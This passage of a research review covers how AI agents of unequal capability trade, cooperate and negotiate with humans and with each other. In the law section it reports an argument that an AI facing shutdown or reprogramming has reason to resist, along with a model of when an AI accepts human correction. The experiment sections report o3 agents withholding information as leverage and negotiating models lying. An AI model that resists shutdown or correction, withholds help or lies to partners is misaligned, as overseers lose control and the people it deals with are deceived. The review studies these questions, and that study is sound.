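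A wide gap might also stop trade altogether. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model agents that each spend a fixed fraction of their money on a partner's products and the rest on their own. Suppose an agent gets a benefit of 1 from each dollar it spends on its own products and b from each dollar it spends on its partner's. If it spends a fraction p of its money on the partner, and the partner spends a fraction q on it, its long-run benefit is proportional to

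q × (pb + 1 − p)/(p + q).

Raising p increases this only if (b − 1)q is more than 1. Since q can't be more than 1, buying the partner's products makes sense only if they are at least twice as good value as the agent's own. An agent that buys from a partner also has less money in the long run, because it keeps any dollar it spends on itself. If a very strong agent gets little from a weak one's products, it will buy none, so money the weak agent spends on it never comes back. The weak agent then does better to produce for itself.

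This result depends heavily on the assumption that spending patterns never change. A real agent could buy one valuable thing from a stronger partner and then stop. Even if Cai and colleagues are right, the weak agent is no worse off than it would be on its own. It misses the gains from trade because the strong agent wants nothing the weak agent sells.

### Law and legal rights

The economist Robin Hanson thinks shared law can protect people who have nothing left to sell. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares the arrival of very capable AI to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care less about whether the locals share their values than about whether the locals respect property. If AIs keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they own.

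Readers objected that AIs might exterminate humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, published the next day, Hanson answered that people today could also agree to exterminate or enslave retirees, but don't. Such an attack would be hard to coordinate, and anyone who joined in would have to worry about being among the next victims. It would also harm the retirees' friends, relatives and business partners. He concluded that AIs would be safest for humans if they were closely integrated into human society.

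On this account, the weak are safe because the strong need protection from one another. Mohseni's main results treat all AIs as a single party, so they leave out this possibility. This protection could fail if strong agents found a dividing line that put the weak on one side and themselves securely on the other. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking at how the law treats people most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Some of these groups have suffered terribly and lost their property, though perhaps less than they would have without law.

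Mohseni also asks who would enforce the law once humans have no leverage. If an AI enforces it, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the constraint is built into each AI, it is a form of alignment. In either case, the law works only because some strong party wants it to.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a period in which neither humans nor AI systems are clearly stronger. Under current law, AI systems are property, so a company may shut down or reprogram one whose goals differ from its own. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have a reason to strike first. The paper models the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side's dominant strategy is to try to disable the other.

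Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans could then make many small deals with AIs that courts can enforce, such as trading computing power for medical research. Both sides would expect to gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. A promise not to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be shut down would not reliably help either, since humans could withdraw it later and it benefits the AI only at their expense.

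Salib and Goldstein's argument uses the same logic as cooperation in a repeated game, so it also fails if the stronger side would earn as much without its partner. They explicitly exclude AIs that could reliably overwhelm humanity, though they expect comparative advantage to keep humans useful for a long time. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade disappear as AI becomes independent, and so does the incentive to respect these rights.

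The weaker side may also act before that happens. If humans expect a worse deal later, they have a reason to stop AI from becoming more capable and independent, even when some later division would leave both sides better off. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans stop it in 65% of possible later situations if the AI has no goodwill, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. Moderate goodwill makes the problem worse because it gives humans a better deal at first, so they have more to lose. The problem disappears once alignment reaches 0.998. A binding promise about later shares would also solve it, but only if it could be enforced against a party that may eventually outthink the enforcer.

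### Whether an independent AI would do harm

An AI that doesn't need humans might leave them alone. The researcher Matthew Barnett, who also favours legal rights for AIs, argues this in the discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024). He says that as a group loses influence, it becomes easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm it. Few people today have goals that the small existing groups of hunter-gatherers obstruct, though they might want to fight hunter-gatherers who ran the world's major governments.

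People destroy wild animals' habitats without wishing them harm, and AIs might treat humans the same way. Barnett gives three reasons to doubt this. Humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and they may be able to enhance their own abilities. Today's AIs may also one day be weaker than newer ones, so they have an interest in a norm that protects less capable agents, much as young people benefit from norms that protect the old.

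The last reason would protect weak AI agents as well as humans, but only if AIs expect their conduct to affect how later AIs treat them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that most people follow norms because they care about fitting in. Among agents without that motive, a norm holds only if someone has the power to enforce it, and a coalition of the strong could agree to abandon it. Byrnes also argued that negotiation does little to protect the weak if they have less to offer each year, because the deals that the strong prefer to a fight become steadily worse for the weak. Barnett answered that such extortion is possible but would still leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth.

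Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If an AI can get all it wants without taking anything that humans have, humans keep their earlier welfare when bargaining fails, even though mutualism has ended. His claim that humans end up worse off requires the AI to want the same resources they do. An AI with a limited goal might not, but one that can always use more land and energy would. His model addresses whether great wealth reaches the weaker side, so Barnett can't settle that question by pointing to how much wealth there is in total.

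Humans may also want to keep the ability to correct an AI, which could work against the AI's interests even if its goal is limited. Mohseni proved that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will accept correction only if it cares enough about humans. Suppose humans give control a weight of 0.3 in their welfare, the AI has fully achieved its goal, and humans with full control would correct it with probability 0.3. For the AI to accept correction, its alignment must be at least 0.5. If better oversight raises the probability of correction to 0.9, the required alignment rises to 0.75, because the AI gives up more by accepting it.

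## Do more capable AI models cooperate less?

If AI models become less cooperative as they become more capable, agents that depend on a partner's goodwill are at greater risk of exploitation. In theory, greater capability could make models either more or less cooperative. A better strategist finds more ways to exploit a partner, but it also looks further ahead, and an agent that cares about later rounds has more reason to cooperate. The first experiments with language models suggested that more capable models do cooperate less.

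### Early results on reasoning models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four companies' models that answer directly with their models that reason step by step first. Each played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, and its reasoning model o1 only 16 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times without reasoning and 3 times with it. Reasoning made little difference for the other two companies. DeepSeek's models cooperated 3 times without it and never with it, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without it and 96 times with it.

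The researchers also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. Free-riders, like extortionists, earned more only when their partners were more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games.

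### Twenty-five models compared

A much larger comparison does not show a steady decline in cooperation as models become more capable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems. Ten of the games measured cooperation, among them four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Most lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number of rounds in advance.

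The models were about equally good at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows the rates for some of the models, along with how often each model cooperated right after its partner had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Developer | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
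| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. This is only a rough baseline for models that mostly played repeated games.

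Anthropic's larger models cooperated far more than its small Haiku models, and GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated 6.3% of the time. Reasoning made little difference. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its V3. Across successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

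Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. This is clearest for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting how a particular model from either company will behave.

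The models also faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the 16 others, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative when its partners cooperate. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each as it did before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round. GPT-5 Nano would have stayed below 2% under the same assumptions. Part of the gap between Opus and Haiku may therefore come from their opponents, although partners also react to how a model treats them.

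### Withholding help that costs nothing

A model that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may just be pursuing its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without that incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, which were spread among the agents. Agents could request pieces and send them to others for free, keeping a copy of whatever they sent. Sending did not affect the sender's revenue, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

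The best policy is simply to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average. Groups of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, completed 17% of that number, while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, a group's success depended mainly on whether the models answered them. When a program answered all the requests, the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the best policy's total.

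| Model | Normal play | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered other agents well but lacked competence at asking and submitting. The o3 agents could do the work, but they held back information. In 39.3% of the private notes they wrote before acting, they explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one note an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. The o3 agents treated sharing information as a trade, although nothing in the set-up rewarded bargaining.

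The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it truthfully answered 95% of requests, yet it completed far fewer tasks when a program made the requests for it. Perhaps it couldn't handle the number of automatic requests. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini also doesn't establish a trend. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, the correlation between general ability and completed tasks was 0.16, and eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction.

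Groups of o3 agents nearly tripled their output, to about 49% of the best policy's total, when senders earned a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece of information they shared. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions produced a smaller gain of 83%. A weaker agent that needs information from a stronger one may therefore do better to offer something in return than to rely on the stronger agent's general instruction to be helpful.

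### When a longer memory hurts

More capable agents can usually track more of their history, which may change how willing they are to cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. The models were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so they had good reason to take later rounds into account.

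In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or more no matter how many past rounds the model was shown. In the other 18, cooperation fell as the model was shown more rounds, though sometimes only slightly. One of the largest drops was in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown 80.

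The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a game of trust, cooperation largely recovered when the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. A long record keeps an old defection visible, along with the retaliation that followed. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation, perhaps because it let models list past wrongs. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

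A short memory can make an agent more forgiving, at some risk to itself. When the researchers paired a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two past rounds with a copy that saw 80, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner in the trust game. It kept offering trust that its partner often did not return.

In an October follow-up, *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) traced much of this effect to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared versions of seven models from successive stages of training. Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

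The raw models also responded less to incentives. In a public goods game, halving what each player got back from every unit contributed lowered their cooperation only from 59.8% to 57.2%, but lowered that of the fully trained versions from 42.2% to 31.4%. Post-training thus made models react more to payoffs as well as to past defections, so a drop in cooperation does not always mean that a model has become less willing to cooperate.

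### Why the studies disagree

Researchers give models different goals and often give them none, so a model can look generous simply because nobody has told it to be selfish. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a disaster may destroy everything the players have left. When the chance of disaster is zero, contributing only lowers a player's own payoff, but four of the five models contributed anyway. After the researchers told each model that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4.

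Instructions to be selfish or cooperative do not always work as intended. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative".

The length of the game also matters, because defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of how a model treats a lasting partner. For example, models defected almost universally in CoopEval's games without mechanisms. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but it cooperated 36.6% of the time in Affonso's games, most of which were repeated. The ranking of models can also reverse between one-shot and repeated games. In *Coopshift*, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more in a one-shot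 public goods game than versions trained only on example answers, but 0.8 points less in repeated play.

Some models cooperate almost as often with changing partners as with a fixed one. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. The rate for Google's small Gemma model fell only from 93% to 88%, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners.

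Models' training data also includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may repeat a familiar answer without working out the game in front of them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "harmony game", which resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma except that cooperating earns a player more whatever its partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not reliably cooperate even in this game. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason before answering, nearly always did. The more capable models cooperated more here because cooperating was the best choice in the game.

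Even irrelevant details can change the results. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their game by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91% depending on the number. A rate from a single version of a game is therefore weak evidence of how cooperative a model is in general.

Finally, companies train their models for different things. Affonso found that Anthropic's models mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other companies' models, and suspects that their training explains this. Comparing companies can't establish the cause, because their models differ in many other ways. *Coopshift* gives better evidence that training matters, because it compares versions of the same model. It also shows that training can raise or lower cooperation. In one model that the researchers followed through seven stages, late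 training on following instructions raised cooperation again.

### Willingness to cooperate and skill at choosing when

A cooperation rate reflects both a model's willingness to cooperate and its skill at choosing when to cooperate. An agent that cooperates with everyone scores 100%, but any defector can exploit it. The CAPRI strategy cooperates with copies of itself and stops cooperating when a partner keeps defecting, so its score would depend on its partners.

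By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 did well in Affonso's games, nearly always returning cooperation and rarely rewarding defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, which invites exploitation. GPT-5 Nano was safe from exploitation, but its partners had no reason to keep cooperating with it.

Behaviour in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, shows which models cooperate only out of self-interest. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in round nine and in none in round ten, the last round. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. De Melo and colleagues found a similar range among newer reasoning models, from continued cooperation to systematic defection at the end. Gemini plays more skilfully if only its own points count, but a weaker agent would be safer with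 Opus. A weaker agent that had to deal with Gemini would do better to leave the end date open.

None of these studies tested the strongest current models, and developers have since replaced many of the models they did test, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3 models. In their October 2026 experiments, Huynh and colleagues included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, but they chose ones that a company might use to run many agents at once.

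Most of the models in those experiments were willing to cooperate but less skilled at adjusting their contributions to the risk. When the researchers asked which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk of disaster, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Luna mostly answered correctly. In the game itself, however, they contributed about 20 units each whether the risk was 10% or 90%. When told that only its own payoff mattered, Luna contributed 7.7 units at the low risk and 20.1 at the high one, but no other model made this switch.

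Luna was also quick to hold back when its partners contributed a lot. With five scripted partners that always gave the maximum, it contributed only 4.5 units, which did no harm because the pool would have reached its target anyway. But with five Grok agents, which tend to contribute more than their share, it also held back while the pool was still short of the target. It contributed 10.5 units in total, about half of an equal share, and left the Grok agents to cover the rest.

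## How much do stronger models take in negotiations?

Negotiation experiments directly measure how two agents divide their gains, which cooperation rates give little information about. A more capable agent may find deals that are worth more to both agents combined, but it may also claim a larger share of that value. If the combined value grows enough, the weaker agent can end up with more even though its share is smaller.

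In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, pairs of models from the weakest tier captured 91.0% of the possible joint gain, and pairs from the strongest tier captured 98.9%. Suppose a weak agent that got half the joint gain with a weak partner switches to a strong one, and the new pair does as well as two strong models. The weak agent then breaks even with 46% of the joint gain (45.5/98.9), so the larger gain makes up for a loss of at most about four percentage points in its share.

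### Larger joint gains and larger shares for the strong

In the broadest test so far, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that as capability rose, agents wasted less of the possible joint gain and stronger agents extracted more from weaker ones. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In these games, the agents allocated items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models.

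Calling a result exploitative requires a standard of fairness. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), the Princeton thesis behind the paper, used Nash's bargaining solution for the items and the treaty. For the shared projects, it used Lindahl cost sharing, under which those who benefit more from a project pay more of its cost. Both standards account for the parties' preferences, so an agent does not count as exploited merely because it ended with less than its partner.

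The kind of negotiation also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. But the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaties, so this stability does not mean that weaker agents were safe. In the funding game, the agents' main problem was coordinating on which projects to fund when money was scarce. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that the effects of greater capability no longer rose steadily when the agents' interests conflicted strongly.

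A model can be skilled at claiming value for itself but less skilled at creating value for both sides. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from business school courses. In one, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with several terms, so each side could give way on what mattered less to it. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87.4% for pairs of business students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved only 80.0%, although Opus 4.5 got better prices than Haiku in Project Deal.

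Sometimes agents' limited knowledge of the people they represent, rather than their ability, limits the joint gain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each gave an agent a book to trade after a short chat about what they liked to read. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

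### How the division shifts

In most of their negotiations, Liang and Xu had a model bargain with a copy of itself. To see the effect of a gap in strength, they also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows how the two sides split the joint gain.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
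| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |

Sellers had an advantage in this set-up, so the fairest comparison averages the two roles. GPT-5-mini, the weaker model, necessarily averages 50% of the gain a pair captures when it negotiates with a copy of itself, but it averages only 41.5% against GPT-5.2. Mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the possible gain and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, so a larger total did almost nothing to offset the smaller share. GPT-5-mini ended up about a sixth worse off with GPT-5.2 than with an equal partner.

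The split depends on more than the gap in general capability. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' flagship models with each other, the differences in share were nearly as large. In the table, each flagship's share is its average against the two rival flagships.

| Model | Partner | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Other flagships | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
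| GPT-5.2 | Other flagships | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | Other flagships | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 47.7% | 41.5% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did little better against its peers than GPT-5-mini did against a stronger model. It was able to find efficient contracts, and two copies of it captured 98.7% of the possible gain. But it bargained weakly as a seller. When it sold to a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the joint gain. A firm that chose its agent by general ability alone could therefore end up with a poor negotiator for its side of the deal.

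In Liang and Xu's negotiations between identical models, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. Patience, meaning how little each round of delay reduced an agent's payoff, affected the split most. Both agents were told these reductions for each side, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. Capability tier accounted for only 8%, but both agents always came from the same tier, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of a capability gap. The models also took less advantage of greater patience than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the gain, but buyers got 40%.

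#### A market for real belongings

Project Deal comes closer to ordinary trade. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded with no further human involvement. In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods.

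Anthropic compared sales of the same item across markets and estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so having a weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the mean price. These estimates are more reliable than the averages given earlier, $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, because those averages cover different items. Most of the $5.55 difference between them disappears when the item is held constant.

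Models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, so the people with Opus were not just better hagglers or owners of more desirable things. The price estimates are less certain because they include only completed sales, which the agents chose. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates partly reflect that skill rather than how well they bargained with a given buyer. The seller would benefit either way, but a rule about haggling would address only the bargaining advantage.

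The experiment also can't show whether a stronger agent increases the two sides' combined gain. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but Haiku agents might otherwise have made some of those deals. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with $100 from their employer. Firms with more at stake might exploit their advantage more.

#### A simulated consumer market

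In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared deals between two R1 agents with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one of them.

Weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than R1 did, but the discounts were small to begin with. Two R1 agents settled on average 6.1% below the retail price, and GPT-3.5 as a buyer got 3.0% off, less than half as much. Weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower than R1 did. Their profits would fall by a larger percentage, because their costs stay the same. If a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80, then at the average discounts in the study, an R1 seller facing an R1 buyer would get $93.89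 and make $13.89, while a GPT-3.5 seller would get $82.65 and make $2.65.

These models are old, and GPT-3.5 was far behind R1 even at the time, so the sizes of the losses are a poor guide to today's markets. The stronger models' advantage is consistent with the newer studies, though. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, larger versions also got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

### How stronger models get more

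Part of the advantage comes from the first offer. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated sales in *The Illusion of Rationality* and found that the opening price closely predicted the final one, with a correlation of 0.78 between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The opening prices clustered at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost the seller. The correlation does not prove that a higher opening price leads to a higher final price, since a firm seller may both open high and concede little. But Cosentino and colleagues also found that opening offers shaped the outcome more than planning over several turns.

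Stronger models also hold out longer. GPT-5.2 took 2.46 rounds on average to sell to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini took 2.03 rounds to sell to GPT-5.2. As sellers, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 and GPT-5-mini made $680.

Weak agents sometimes reveal their bargaining position. In the consumer study, sellers often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers answered even though they were instructed not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that amount. Buyers' agents with large budgets also bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one.

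Lying seems to help a little. Zhu, Cui and colleagues used AI judges to identify lies and found that models that lied more than their partners took larger shares, but the largest possible difference in lying went with only about three more percentage points of the joint gain. Lies were often more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in those over price alone.

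Negotiating over price alone may also favour strong models because neither side can make up for a bad price with a better term elsewhere. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain when it negotiated the price of a property with business students. It took 46.2% when they negotiated a job offer with several terms, which was not significantly different from half, but the students had received extra coaching for that task.

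Zhang and colleagues found that letting a model reason more before it answered did not reliably improve its bargaining. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning by GPT-5.2 led to faster agreements but did not change the split. The unchanged split is less surprising because both sides reasoned more in their test.

Telling an agent to be tough has not helped much either. Project Deal participants who asked for hard bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference arose because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In Project Swap, which repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

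More elaborate support can narrow the gap. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave models two extra modules, one to track the other side's apparent preferences and one to plan each round. In negotiations over several terms, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th among 13 models, while the best models improved only slightly. But the modules made some of the weaker negotiators worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating the value of such deals fell from 80.0% to 56.8%.

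### Unfair shares and net losses

Nearly all these results are unfair by some standard, but the studies use different standards. Zhang and colleagues compare the outcome with a theoretical fair division, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare it with the deal that two strong agents would have made. In Project Deal, the natural standard is the price the same item fetched when a different model sold it. The weaker side got too little by each of these standards, which makes the finding more convincing than if it depended on one definition. The size of the unfairness still depends on the standard. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it got 47.7% of the gain, which is close to an equal split but ten points less than it got from a buyer like itself.

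Net losses are rarer, and most happen without a strong opponent. The money-losing contracts in Liang and Xu's study arose when weak models bargained with copies of themselves, and were concentrated in the two models that could not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini made a losing contract in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in the same tier that could reason. In about four fifths of the losing contracts, the buyer had overestimated what it would earn from the goods. When flagship models from different companies met, only 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss for one side.

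The other studies found a similar pattern. In *PieArena*, four of the weaker negotiators accepted terms worse than walking away in 2% to 5% of cases, while most models almost never did. In the consumer market, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of its negotiations as a seller, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so in 0.3%.

Qwen2.5-7B also broke its budget in 11.8% of its negotiations as a buyer. Breaking a budget is not always a net loss. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. If the agent's owner valued the phone at $950, the owner still gained from the purchase, but an owner who could not afford it would be in trouble. Some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price after revealing what they could spend. These buyers suffered a net loss because they could have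 paid the retail price elsewhere, and in these cases the seller's tactics contributed to the loss.

An automatic check before signing, such as the one Liang and Xu recommend, would stop most deals that leave an agent worse off, but it would let through every deal that gives an agent an unfair share of the joint gain, such as 41.5%.

### Losses that go unnoticed

After the trading in Project Deal, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, without saying which models had acted for them. The participants rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Haiku in one mixed market and by Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

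This suggests, but is far from proving, that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus before a standard test could rule out chance. Because the rating scale runs in both directions, deals that were unfair to buyers could cancel out deals that were unfair to sellers. Some of the 11 may have been right to prefer Haiku's results, since getting an item one wants can matter more than saving a few dollars. On the other hand, the participants could compare four versions of the same week, while someone who uses an agent in a real market sees only one.

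Refusing unfair offers is a much weaker defence if the losing agent doesn't notice that they are unfair. Refusals make low offers unprofitable only if the responder refuses them more often than fair ones. A responder that can't tell the two apart refuses both equally often, so the proposer does better with low offers however often the responder refuses. Very unfair offers are easier to recognise, so refusal limits how much the proposer can extract but doesn't prevent extraction.

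In one large competition, an agent's manner greatly affected how much it gained. People from over 40 countries designed the agents, which met in more than 180,000 negotiations. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Another agent was told to behave like a therapist, build rapport, and use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached agreements, claimed value for itself and left its partners satisfied.

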